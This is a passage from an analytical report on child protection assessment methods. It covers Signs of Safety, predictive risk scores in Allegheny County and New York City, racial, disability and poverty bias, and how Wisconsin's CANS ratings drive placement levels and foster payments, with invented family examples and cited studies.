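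Reviews of individual deaths can show how a worker came to trust a dangerous parent, and agencies should learn from them, but they cannot fill this gap. Investigators choose these cases because a child died, so they do not see the families in which the same trust was justified. To judge whether Signs of Safety made the mistake more likely, they would also need to know how often workers made it without Signs of Safety. Risk checklists can also mislead workers, for example when a screener is reassured by a low score for a child who is later hurt.

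An agency can check its own files for false optimism. For each strength listed on an assessment map, a supervisor could ask what danger it protects the child from, who has seen it work, and when.

### Fewer removals and safer children

The English trial did not measure safety. Taylor and colleagues write that their analysis cannot establish whether children are safer or happier when councils offer conferences, or whether conferences do any harm. Even so, supporters often describe the trial as proof that conferences keep children safe. Family Rights Group's *Family group conference (FGC) research and briefings* states that the trial "definitively shows" that conferences keep children safely within their families. Foundations also uses the word "safely".

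Suppose there are 100 children in each group. After a year, about 45 children are in care in the group without a referral and 36 in the group with one. The nine fewer children in care may all be living safely with parents or relatives who would not otherwise have had enough support. But the trial's figures would be the same if six were safe and three were in homes where someone was hurting them.

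Keeping a child out of care is good for the child only if the alternative is better. When the trial's results came out, the children's minister, David Johnston, said that children kept out of care would have better outcomes as young people. Children in care have worse health and education on average than other children, but most other children have not suffered abuse or neglect. Sheehan and colleagues point out that studies with a fairer comparison, between children in care and children who stayed with or returned to troubled families, have tended to find that care can lead to better outcomes. Those studies did not assign children at random either, and they do not show that a particular child would be better off in care, but they do mean that not every avoided removal can be counted as a success.

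The statistics also depend on legal categories. The child in the invented family would count as in care if the grandmother became an official foster carer, but not if the child moved in with her by private agreement. The child's daily life and distance from the former partner could be the same either way. The official placement might even be better for the child, because the grandmother would get an allowance and the council would have to check on them.

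A fall in removals is still worth having if children are equally safe, because separation is painful and can be harmful in itself. Researchers need evidence from outside the child protection system to show that they are. Grimon and Mills had hospital records for the Colorado trial of risk scores, but no comparable trial of a strength-based method has used such records. England's national ECHILD database now links hospital, school and social care records. If researchers could lawfully identify the 2,548 children from the English trial in it, they could check whether those in the referred group later had more injuries or missed more school than the others.

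## Do risk scores measure danger, or poverty, race and past agency contact?

The Colorado trial measured harm with hospital records, but most risk models predict what an agency will do. Critics argue that the scores therefore reflect how poor a family is, how often it has dealt with the authorities and, indirectly, its race. Supporters reply that screeners without a score are biased too. Both claims can be true, because a score that reflects these things could still make screeners' decisions fairer.

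### How past decisions enter a score

The Allegheny tool predicts removal, which caseworkers request and judges order. A model fitted to past removals reproduces their choices, right or wrong.

Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 children in each of two neighbourhoods, and 100 in each are in serious danger. Its workers are more willing to remove children in the first neighbourhood, so they remove 60 of the 100 there and 40 of the 100 in the second. A model that uses neighbourhood as a predictor will put the average chance of removal at 6 per cent in the first and 4 per cent in the second, although the danger is the same. Testing the model on other cases from the same agency would not reveal the problem, because the same workers decided those cases.

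The problem can grow once the agency starts using the score. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and a removal usually happens only after an investigation. Each removal then counts as a correct prediction and may enter the data for the next version of the model. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, calls this a feedback loop. Allegheny weakens the loop by hiding the score from investigators, but a family that is not investigated is still much less likely to have a child removed than one that is.

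Public records also cover some families far better than others. The county's data warehouse includes a mother's treatment for depression if Medicaid pays for it, but not if she pays a private therapist herself. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues in her book *Automating Inequality* that such tools oversample the poor, and *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) discusses this criticism. ACLU researchers calculated that a family's use of county mental health and similar services could raise a child's score by as many as three points out of 20, according to *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, an Associated Press investigation published by Youth Today.

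An earlier referral can raise the next score even if the investigator found nothing. Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother, told reporters she is "still in the database" after two investigations that the city's agency judged unfounded. She blames an ex-boyfriend for the first and a disgruntled business partner for the second.

Leaving out unfounded referrals would lose some information, because they predict later referrals well in the studies that Child Welfare Monitor cites. However, a later referral is also contact with the agency. If a neighbour with a grudge calls three times, the second and third calls will make the first look like an accurate warning.

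Another problem is that screeners see one score for the whole household, set by the highest-scoring child. In an ACLU example, siblings aged 5, 10 and 15 score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the youngest, but the screener sees a high-risk label because of the eldest. Families with more children have more chances of a high score, and referrals involving Black children in Allegheny tend to name more children. The ACLU calculates that the household rule labels 33 per cent of Black households and 20 per cent of other households high-risk, although the model does not use race as a predictor.

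Developers can change some of what a risk score measures. The Allegheny tool's developers left criminal history and postcodes out of the tool they built for Los Angeles County because of local concerns about race, but they kept such data in the Allegheny tool. Allegheny has since dropped public benefits as a predictor. Oregon included race in its model and then applied a "fairness correction", but abandoned the tool in 2022 over concerns about equity.

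A score that reflects poverty may still indicate danger, since the cash studies suggest that poverty causes some maltreatment. Vaithianathan and colleagues' 2019 report included an external validation with a classification of hospital injuries. But even a strong link between scores and injuries would not show that poor and richer families get equal scores when their children are in equal danger.

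### Disability and health records

The Allegheny tool has at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and records of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for disabled people on low incomes. WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reports that the county defended using these data because they are "predictive of the outcomes" and disabled parents may need more support. The county has removed some of these data from later versions.

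Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, objects that such variables describe a parent's condition, not their behavior. Disabled parents are over-represented in the system, but she knows of no evidence that they harm their children more often. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, replies that every child welfare risk tool she knows of, on paper or computer, considers parents' mental health and substance use. That is a fair answer to people who prefer checklists, but LaLiberte's objection applies to checklists as well.

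The best-known case involves Lauren and Andrew Hackney, a Pennsylvania couple. Lauren has attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, which affects her memory, and Andrew has a comprehension disorder and damage from a stroke. In 2021 their baby daughter began to refuse her bottles during a formula shortage. Their doctor sent them to hospital, where the baby recovered, and the county then took her into foster care. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* quotes their lawyer, Robin Frank, who says a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." Under the county's rules, caseworkers never see the score. The county will not disclose it, so the Hackneys cannot find out whether their score was high or whether it mattered.

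At least one mistake in the case seems to have been human. When a social worker asked Andrew Hackney how often he fed the baby, he took the question literally and said twice a day. The worker scolded him, and he struggled to explain that the baby's mother, grandmother and aunt fed her too.

Frank filed a complaint with the US Justice Department, whose civil rights lawyers were already asking about the tool. She says the department opened an investigation in February 2023 into whether the tool violates the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars public bodies from discriminating against disabled people. The department declined to comment, and no outcome appears to be public.

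The Justice Department found that Arizona's child protection agency relied on stereotypes about disabled parents. Its staff delayed returning a child to a mother with autism because of general worries about her disability rather than anything she had done. Deleting health data from a model would not prevent a caseworker from making that mistake.

### Families scored in New York City

Since 2018, New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a model designed to predict severe harm instead of removal. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) draws on the agency's internal audit. Staff built the 279-variable model from cases in 2013 and 2014 in which a child was severely harmed. It selects open investigations for review by senior specialists, who can handle only 200 or 300 a month. The specialists may tell investigators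 to interview more people, consult lawyers or refer the family to services.

A score that predicts severe harm comes closer to measuring danger than one that predicts removal, but many of its predictors still describe a family's circumstances and its past contact with the agency. They include the neighbourhood, the mother's age, the parents' health, and the number of calls about a child and their length in minutes. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a critical article on the agency's algorithms, which now number six, also lists whether a parent was abused as a child and how well the family manages money. People in New York report Black families at seven times the rate of white families, so counting calls carries that difference into the score, whatever its cause.

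The audit acknowledged that the data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases". It also found that the model's warnings are more likely to be wrong than right, because severe harm is so rare. But the model identified past cases of severe harm better than the agency's earlier rules, which picked out babies under one and parents who misused drugs or alcohol. This is an advantage because the specialists need some way to choose cases. The agency says it checks whether the model works equally well for each racial group. It has not studied whether the extra reviews help children.

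Karlena Hamblin, a 29-year-old mother in Brooklyn, has a history much like that of the mother in the invented family. She grew up in foster care and developed symptoms of postnatal depression after her son was born. She admitted herself to a psychiatric ward while her sister looked after him, and he entered foster care in 2017. Summaries of the agency's later meetings record that she "advocates well for herself and her children" and has support from relatives and friends.

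The agency had recorded her strengths. Several of the variables that journalists have described would count her age, neighbourhood, mental health and past involvement, but none would count those strengths. Her score is unknown because the agency does not tell families, their lawyers or even its own caseworkers when the model flags a case.

### Domestic abuse survivors

Suppose the mother in the invented family called the police twice, spent a month in a refuge, moved her child to a new school and started therapy. A worker who talked to her could recognise each step as protective. In administrative records, the same steps might appear as police contact, homelessness, a change of school and mental health treatment.

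In *Beyond the Risk Score*, Mandel and Reymundo Mandel argue that predictive models penalise survivors in this way. Repeated calls to the agency may come from a mother seeking help, or from a violent partner making false reports to harass her. Records may also omit what she did to keep a child well. If she got a sick child to the doctor despite her partner's attempts to stop her, the file may say only that the child is "medically up to date", and no model could infer her effort from that.

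Both writers help run the Safe & Together Institute, which sells agencies a rival method of assessing domestic abuse, and their article has no data on how often models misjudge survivors. Independent research supports part of their argument. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* describes interviews with New York parents who sought help with problems such as domestic violence and postnatal depression. The people they turned to reported them to the child abuse hotline without their knowledge.

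A high score may still be right in such a case, because the child may be in danger from the former partner however well the mother has acted. But the score does not show who is creating the danger, and a worker who reads it as a judgement on the mother may set her a list of tasks and never speak to the former partner. Mandel and Reymundo Mandel want workers to record what each parent does, including how the abusive parent's behaviour has caused problems recorded in the file as the other parent's. A danger statement in Signs of Safety would serve much the same purpose, because it names the person and the behaviour.

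### Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander families

In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander families in Australia, grandparents, aunts, uncles and others share the work of raising a child. One family described this to researchers as "one community, many eyes". Wanganeen, Krakouer and Bromfield, in *Child Protection Risk Assessment and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Children*, argue that agencies judge these families by standards that suit a household of two parents and their children. They especially criticise how workers use attachment theory, which psychologists developed mainly by watching white mothers with their babies. A worker who looks for one close bond may mistake shared care for neglect.

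Administrative data could lead to a similar mistake. If a child sleeps at three relatives' homes in turn, a database may show an unstable address. A model like Allegheny's could use each extra carer's jail and child protection records but not the care that person gives, as with the grandmother in the invented family.

History makes old records especially misleading for these families. From the early 1900s, Australian governments forcibly removed Aboriginal children for more than six decades, often describing poverty as neglect. A grandmother's file may therefore show what the government did to her family but not how her family cared for her. This history also gives her relatives good reason to distrust caseworkers. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) cites research on tools that used a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict maltreatment.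 Such tools would treat that distrust as a sign of danger.

Wanganeen and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the actuarial tool Queensland used failed a test of racial equity and produced many false positives for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children. They also cite an earlier study which found that Indigenous status predicted later reports and investigations better than a "high risk" rating did. The tool may have missed hardships these families faced, or people may have reported them more readily whatever the danger. These explanations are hard to separate in the earlier study because the outcomes it measured, reports and investigations, were themselves contacts with the agency.

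Queensland has stopped using Structured Decision Making, and New South Wales has decided to do the same, largely because Aboriginal communities do not accept it. Workers fill in the tool's forms themselves, so the Australian evidence concerns checklists more than automated models. A strength-based form does not solve the problem by itself either. A 2018 review by Western Australia's Commissioner for Children and Young People criticised how the state's workers used Signs of Safety with Aboriginal families, partly because workers involved the families too little. A worker cannot record a kinship network as a strength if nobody from it takes part in the assessment.

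### Bias in decisions made without a score

These criticisms do not show that agencies would treat families more fairly without scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to overlook it if the child was white.

A 2026 study of Michigan by Baron and other economists found that a call about a Black child was 55 per cent more likely to lead to foster care than a call about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. The economists did not observe maltreatment directly, and used a new investigation within six months as a stand-in. Hotline screeners accounted for at most 19 per cent of the disparity, so most of it arose after screening, where a tool like Allegheny's has no direct effect.

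Part of the difference between racial groups may reflect real danger. Black children in the United States have higher rates of infant death, low birth weight and premature birth, and the gap in substantiated abuse is about as large. Several studies found that racial gaps in referrals and foster care shrank or reversed after adjusting for income. An agency that investigated every racial group at the same rate could therefore miss children in danger. A fair comparison has to account for risk, which is itself hard to measure.

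### What changed in Allegheny County

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 referrals from 2010 to September 2019 that the county was free to screen out, most of them for neglect. They counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and they calculated risk scores retroactively for older cases. Before the county began using the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals counted as Black than those involving white children. Differences in the allegations, the children and the risk score explained less than half of this gap.

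After the tool arrived in August 2016, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31 per cent. Among referrals with the highest scores, where the default is to investigate, it fell by 6.0 points. The overall gap dropped sharply in the first year and then widened again, but the reduction among the highest-scoring referrals lasted.

The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. This estimate, which again uses abuse referrals as a comparison, is less certain than the screening result and only weakly significant (p < 0.10). A simple comparison of the years before and after shows a statistically stronger fall of 1.9 points, but it cannot rule out other causes.

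The researchers also looked at two kinds of error. They counted a false negative when the county screened out a referral and a child entered foster care within six months. The table shows the two ways they defined a false positive.

| Share of all referrals, before → after | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal | 3.0 → 2.7 per cent | 1.5 → 1.2 per cent |
| Screened in, but no removal | 42.8 → 41.2 per cent | 37.0 → 35.6 per cent |
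| Screened in, but nothing substantiated | 24.8 → 20.2 per cent | 21.7 → 17.8 per cent |

Every figure improved except among the highest-scoring families, where more investigations ended without a removal. Meanwhile, false positives rose among the abuse referrals that the tool did not affect. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the highest-scoring families may still have gained from services. They also suggest that the tool narrowed the racial gap partly by adding high-risk white families whom screeners used to miss, so the smaller gap does not mean that far fewer Black families were investigated.

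The agency's own later decisions determine what counts as an error here, so a wrongful removal makes the decision to investigate look correct. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that removals can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so a fall in errors over time is still informative. That is reasonable for the trend, but the table still does not measure how many children were safe.

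Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county and have disclosed interests in a data consultancy. Other researchers have found smaller changes. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2019 figures show the screening gap narrowing by 2.0 points. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, who are critics of the tool, published a reanalysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). Their figures imply a fall of only 0.7 points, from 7.8 to 7.1. These two studies counted children instead of referrals and covered shorter periods, which may explain much of the difference. All three studies point to a narrower gap. Grimon and Mills also found narrower racial gaps with a score in Colorado, though their data included very few Black children.

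### The score without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny if the score alone had decided. They used the tool's first version and assumed that the county would investigate every child who scored 15 or more. The county then sent them better data, and the reanalysis gave these results:

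| Children investigated, 2016–2018 | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9 per cent | 50.0 per cent | 17.9 points |
| By workers with the score | 50.2 per cent | 43.1 per cent | 7.1 points |

The original paper had put the gaps at 20 and 9 points, so its main finding still holds. In that paper, the score alone had also seemed 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but with the new data it was 2 points less accurate. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

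Interviews suggested that workers had offset the score by considering the whole referral and discounting facts they thought irrelevant. GroupLens' article of the same title (2022) describes a case in which a worker looked at criminal records only for signs of drug use and said that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Other research on Allegheny found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when a technical fault had made it wrong.

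Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never designed the tool to work without people. Cheng and colleagues also call it hypothetical, but note that critics fear a county short of money might automate the decision. Investigating everyone who scored 15 or more would have meant visiting 58 per cent of all the children, many more than the workers chose. A stricter cut-off could have produced a different gap.

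The reply is a good defence of how Allegheny uses its tool, but Black children still received high scores more often. This may be because they faced more danger, because agencies had more records on their families, or both.

An example with invented figures helps reconcile the two studies. Suppose screeners used to investigate 70 per cent of high-scoring Black families and 60 per cent of high-scoring white families. A default to investigate raises both figures to 80 per cent, which removes the gap between families with similar scores. But if past referrals push more Black families into the high-scoring group, more of them will still be investigated under the default. Using a score can therefore narrow the disparities in human decisions even if the score measures past contact with the agency.

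Researchers could test how much a score reflects past agency contact by using hospital records to compare injury rates among children who have the same score but very different amounts of family history on file. If children with long files were injured less often than others with the same score, the model would be overestimating the danger in families the agency already knows.

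## What happens when strengths and trauma are put into scoring tools

If scores are misleading because they record only a family's troubles, an agency could try also scoring the family's strengths and trauma. Several US states already do this for children in care, with a form called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). A worker rates the child, and software uses the ratings to recommend a type of placement. In Wisconsin, the software also uses them to calculate a payment to the foster parents.

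### How CANS rates a strength

John Lyons and the Praed Foundation wrote CANS, and Lyons helped Wisconsin adapt it, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Summary of proposed rule*. Under the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *CANS Desk Guide* (2023), workers should complete the form within 30 days of a child's placement in a foster home and every six months after that. The version for children aged five and over covers trauma, daily life, school, culture, emotions, behaviour and risks such as running away. It also lists 17 strengths, including optimism, talents, friendships and extended family. Separate sections cover the current caregiver and the person the child is due to live with permanently.

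The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families (2025) defines the ratings in its foster care rule.

| Rating | For a need | For a strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a special need | A "centerpiece" strength |
| 1 | A history or a concern | A useful strength |
| 2 | A moderate special need | An identified strength |
| 3 | An intensive special need | No strength identified |

A high number always means someone should act, either to meet a need or to build up a strength. That works well in a conversation about a child's plan, but it causes trouble when someone adds the numbers together, because a missing strength then counts as much as an intensive need.

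A child rated "no strength identified" may also have strengths that nobody has asked about. In its FAQ, the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families tells workers to rate each item on what they know so far, so a child whose hobbies and relatives haven't been discussed may get a row of 3s. Kentucky's risk checklist has the opposite fault, because an unanswered question tends to lower the score.

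### The invented child under Wisconsin's rules

Suppose the agency removes the six-year-old in the invented family because the former partner has moved back in, and places the child with foster parents who are strangers. Three weeks later, the child has nightmares about the violence, panics when an adult is late, misses about a day of school a week and has twice slipped out of the house alone.

Two workers rate the child separately. One has talked to the grandmother and knows that the child loves drawing and was on the way to the grandmother's house both times. The other has talked only to the foster parents, who caught the child at the end of the street. All the items not shown in the table have harmless ratings.

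| Item | Worker who met the grandmother | Worker who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment to trauma | 2 | 2 |
| Anxiety | 2 | 2 |
| School attendance | 2 | 2 |
| Running away | 2 | 2 |
| Strength: extended family | 0 | 3 |
| Strength: lasting relationships | 1 | 3 |
| Strength: natural supports | 1 | 3 |
| Strength: talents and interests | 1 | 3 |
| **Level of need** | 3 | 3 |
| **Supplemental points** | 8 | 20 |

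The level of need, from 1 to 6, indicates what kind of home the child should have. For level 3, the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Child/Youth Assessed Level of Need* requires a 2 or 3 on at least one of 13 emotional and behavioural items, which include anxiety and adjustment to trauma. It also requires a serious rating on a second list, where a 2 for running away is enough. Level 4 requires something more, such as a 3 for suicide risk, any sign of fire-setting or a significant medical need. The invented child is therefore at level 3, which corresponds to a foster home certified for "moderate treatment".

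Strengths do not affect this result. According to the desk guide, the level reflects a child's "identified needs and strengths", but none of the 17 strengths appears in the criteria for any level. The closest criterion to a strength is whether a caregiver who already knows the child is available. If one is, a child who meets none of the higher criteria is at level 1 instead of level 2.

The grandmother's presence in the child's life could have led to level 1, but the child's attempts to reach her lead to level 3. CANS has follow-up questions about whether a runaway child goes to the same place each time and whether that place is safe, though the level criteria don't include them. The desk guide describes the tool as about the "what" and not the "why", but a trauma-informed worker would want to know why the child kept leaving. The agency could still place the child with the grandmother by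 granting an exception and recording what extra support she would get.

Strength ratings do affect how much foster parents are paid. Wisconsin adds up the points for needs and strengths rated 2 or 3 and multiplies the total by a dollar amount that the department sets. The state counts only some items. If these eight are among them and each adds its rating in points, the four needs give 8 points in both columns, and the second worker's four missing strengths add another 12. At an invented $10 a point, the foster parents would receive $80 a month on top of the basic rate from the first worker's form and $200 from the second's.

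The two columns describe the same child, and the foster parents lose $120 a month because one worker made the effort to ring the grandmother. Paying more could be justified when a child really has no friends, relatives or interests, because the foster parents will have to do more.

She might do even worse if she took the child in herself. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026) gives a basic payment of $384 a month for a home certified at level 1, and $495 for a child of this age in a home with a higher certification. Level 1 is open only to people who already know the child. Level 1 homes also cannot receive supplements, so the grandmother would get at least $111 a month less than strangers unless she obtained a higher certification.

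### Do children do better where the algorithm would place them?

Illinois researchers used 3,911 placement records from four years to compare a CANS algorithm with teams of professionals who decided where children in care should live. The algorithm could recommend ordinary foster care, specialised foster care, a group home or residential treatment. Like Wisconsin's level of need, it used ratings of needs and risky behaviour but not of strengths. For residential treatment, a child had to meet two requirements. The first was either a developmental need or two 3s or three 2s on the emotional items, and the second was one 3 or three 2s for behaviour such as self-harm or fire-setting.

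When the team's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation, children's wellbeing improved in every type of placement. Children placed in less restrictive settings than the algorithm recommended started with milder problems but improved less than children whose placements matched the recommendation. Children placed in more restrictive settings than recommended started with worse problems, and the results for their progress were less clear.

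This is weak evidence that teams should follow the algorithm. Children with milder problems have less room to improve, and teams may have chosen ordinary homes for them because their problems were milder. A team might also have known of an aunt who could cope with a difficult child, which the algorithm could not take into account. Teams and the algorithm may have agreed more often in straightforward cases. The study did not use random assignment, which is the only way to rule out these explanations.

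A 2015 Tennessee study found that placements consistent with a CANS algorithm were more stable than others. *Predictors of placement disruptions in foster care* (Vreeland, Ebert and colleagues) cites this as support for using CANS in decisions. However, an agency may depart from the algorithm because no suitable home is free, and a child placed in whatever home is available is likely to move again.

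Vreeland and colleagues' own study covered 8,853 young people aged 5 to 19 who entered care in Tennessee between 2012 and 2017. Each had a CANS assessment within 30 days of their first placement. They had 3.1 placements on average, and half of the first placements lasted 80 days or less. Those with more disruptive behaviour tended to move more often. But the CANS scores and the child's age together explained only 11 per cent of the variation in the number of placements, and 6 per cent of the variation in how long the first one lasted.

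Children with more depression, anxiety and similar problems stayed slightly longer in their first placement once the analysis allowed for their other difficulties. Vreeland and colleagues suggest that anxious children may be more compliant. The finding is a reason not to treat a stable placement as proof that a child is doing well, since some placements may last because an unhappy child causes no trouble.

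### Ratings that set foster parents' pay

In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied how workers use such tools day to day. Over eight months in 2019 and 2020, one researcher sat in on 55 meetings at a Midwestern agency responsible for about 1,300 children. The team also interviewed 20 staff members.

State law required the agency to use CANS. The tool was originally meant to give everyone involved in a child's care a shared picture of the child, and 12 of the 20 staff found the first assessment useful for this. But the state had also tied foster parents' pay to the ratings, and 17 knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool". Once a worker had entered the ratings, the software calculated the payment. If the foster parents thought it was too low, workers raised the ratings until it was high enough. New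 workers learned how to do this from their colleagues. One supervisor said, "Children are being exploited for payment."

Nearly every incentive pushed the ratings up. Foster parents who took a child to therapy and helped the child settle could lose money at the next assessment. Workers feared that foster parents who felt underpaid would end the placement, and another move could harm the child. A proper assessment required talking to teachers and relatives, but workers with heavy caseloads often had time only for the foster parents, who had a financial interest in a high rating.

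The inflated ratings also led to services for the children, and twelve of the staff said that some children were getting help they did not need. One case manager described a therapist who kept asking a child why they were so sad, when the child was not sad. The ratings stayed on file, so a model later built from them would base its predictions partly on what it cost to keep a foster parent.

Some of this was avoidable. Supervisors could approve an "exceptional" payment for extra costs, but busy workers found it easier to change the ratings. Wisconsin's desk guide also addresses two other staff complaints. Staff objected that CANS covers only the past 30 days and so misses a child who has a severe crisis every holiday season, but Wisconsin lets workers include earlier events when this is in the child's interest. It also tells them to keep recording a need if the child is coping only because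 of help that has to continue, which should protect foster parents whose efforts are working. These rules are sensible, but they do little good if workers rush to fill in the form the night before it is due.

### The trafficking tool and the trauma tool

The same agency had to screen foster children over ten for sex trafficking, using a checklist that sorted warning signs into "at-risk", "high-risk" and "confirmed". Three at-risk signs, or one high-risk or confirmed sign, meant the worker had to refer the child to a specialist team. The signs included unexplained money or clothes and a refusal to talk about an older partner.

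Thirteen of the 20 staff said the checklist had made them think of signs they would otherwise have missed. Fifteen said it left out too much context. One case manager was working with a teenager who had a long-term boyfriend, and colleagues who had seen the checklist asked whether he was her pimp. A referral would have given the girl a new case manager just as she had come to trust her current one. The specialists thought many of the cases they were receiving did not need them.

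Saxena and colleagues did not check how many of these referrals were justified. A worker who trusts a teenager can be wrong about her boyfriend, so the complaints do not prove that the threshold was too low. But they suggest that the list was more useful for starting a discussion than for deciding who should take over the case.

Staff much preferred a trauma-informed tool that the agency had developed itself, called Seven Essential Ingredients, or 7ei. The team discusses and scores the child and the caregivers in seven areas:

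- how much trauma there has been ("prevalence");
- its impact;
- whether the adults have come to see the child's behaviour differently ("perspective shift");
- how well the child manages emotions ("regulation");
- relationships;
- "reasons to be", or roughly what gives the child's life meaning;
- the caregivers' capacity.

The team then decides what to do about the areas that matter most in each case. In the invented case, it might ask why the child keeps slipping out and arrange for the grandmother to visit every weekend.

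One of the agency's consultants told the researchers about a boy who "completely shut down" with a wealthy foster family in a five-bedroom house. He did far better with an aunt in Chicago, who had two bedrooms and five other children. The foster family had looked suitable because they had money and training, but the boy needed his own family and culture.

Seventeen of the 20 staff liked how 7ei encouraged them to think of solutions together. A case manager said it "helps guide my thought process but doesn't tell me what to do". However, 11 complained about the extra work. Saxena and colleagues also credit 7ei with more stable placements, but the research on trauma-informed programmes in general is too weak to show whether the tool was responsible.

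7ei's content may not explain its popularity, since CANS also has many questions about trauma and strengths. A clearer difference is that changes in a 7ei score had no automatic consequences. No foster parent's income depended on the score, and no child changed case manager because of it. The agency's leaders had refused to combine the seven scores into one index because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate a single number. If the state started to pay foster parents by 7ei score, workers would probably treat it much as they treated CANS.

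### Case notes and risk ratings in Washington

A rating can leave out what the worker knows even when no money is at stake. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared two records that the same workers made of the same families in Washington State. One was their ratings on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that more than 30 states have adopted. The other was their case notes, which earlier researchers had coded for a study of 2,000 cases.

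| Risk that the notes described | Share of these cases rated "no risk" on the form |
|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5 per cent |
| Economic hardship | 27.2 per cent |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0 per cent |
| No basic resources | 22.6 per cent |
| Child in a poor emotional state | 17.8 per cent |
| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.5 per cent |

Mismatches also occurred in the other direction. In 45 per cent of cases where the notes indicated no concern about a child's ability to protect themselves, the form still showed a moderate or higher risk.

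These are not error rates, since either record could be wrong. A worker may have written the notes and filled in the form at different times, or learned something in between. Both records can also be right. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a worker who records a high risk because someone sexually abused a child, then writes in the notes that the danger is over because the parent acted to protect the child. Signs of Safety would call this existing safety, and anyone who used only the ratings would miss it.

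The researchers also looked at which items were associated with a high overall risk rating. The parent's cooperation with the agency had the largest odds ratio, 1.52, so the odds of a high rating rose by about half with each step towards poor cooperation. A caregiver's stress and lack of warmth towards the child were also associated with a high rating. Workers supplied both the items and the overall rating, so the result describes how they formed their opinions rather than what put children in danger.

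If the mother in the invented family is too frightened to answer the door, her worker could easily rate her poorly for cooperation and let that affect the ratings for parenting and warmth. In Washington, ratings for cooperation were strongly correlated with ratings for both. A model built on such ratings would count the mother's fear several times. Adding a trauma item would not solve this if the same worker filled it in with the same impression of her.

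### Predicting which children go home

Case notes might give better predictions than ratings because they contain details that ratings leave out. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested this with records from 277 families at a Midwestern agency that was trying to return children to their parents.

The agency used two assessments, usually at the start and end of its work with a family. In one, parents answered questions about their attitudes to raising children. In the other, workers rated how the family was functioning from −3 to +2, where a score above zero meant a strength. The researchers also used software to sort the words of the case notes into 19 topics and measure how much each family's notes dealt with each topic. They then trained 14 models on different combinations of these data to predict whether the child went home.

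| Best model using | Share of children who did not go home that it identified |
|---|---|
| Assessment scores only | 16.7 per cent |
| Topics in the case notes only | 35.7 per cent |

The model in the first row correctly predicted the outcome for 86.4 per cent of families. One of the study's comparisons suggests that about 80 per cent of the children went home, so predicting a return for every child would have been nearly as accurate. Choosing 20 per cent of families at random would have found 20 per cent of the children who did not go home, slightly more than the assessment scores did.

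The study is too small to support Moon and colleagues' conclusion that the scores are largely irrelevant to whether a child goes home. The best score-based model used the parents' questionnaire, which was available for only 145 families. At the same 80 per cent rate, about 29 of the children in these families did not go home, and the researchers could test the model on only some of them. One or two more correct predictions could have changed the figure considerably.

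The advantage of the notes is uncertain for the same reason. The model also used notes that would not yet exist when a real forecast was made. Workers wrote them throughout the case, so the later ones might mention a missed court date or a plan for adoption. A fair test would use only notes from the first few weeks. Even with the later notes, the model missed nearly two thirds of the children who did not go home.

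Whether a child goes home also depends on a court, which hears a recommendation that workers justify with the same scores and notes. An assessment could therefore describe a family's problems well and still fail to predict the judge's decision.

### Do protective factors improve prediction?

Adding protective factors to a model improves its predictions only if they contain information that the risk factors do not. "Has a relative who helps" adds nothing if the model already includes "has no support". It could add something if the relative makes a difference mainly to families in difficulty. In an invented example, half of the families with a violent former partner have a relative who visits every day. Of these families, 15 per cent come back to the agency, compared with 45 per cent of the others. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a model that omits the visits will predict 30 per cent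 for both, while a model that includes them can separate the groups.

To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers would compare two models' predictions for new families, one using risk factors alone and the other adding protective factors. Validation studies often address a different question. In Spain, García-Mollá, Carbonell and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Validation of the Adolescent and Children in Risk of Abuse*, tested a scale of 18 protective factors that social workers complete. The sample was 616 children known to 286 workers, and nearly half of the children had been removed from home.

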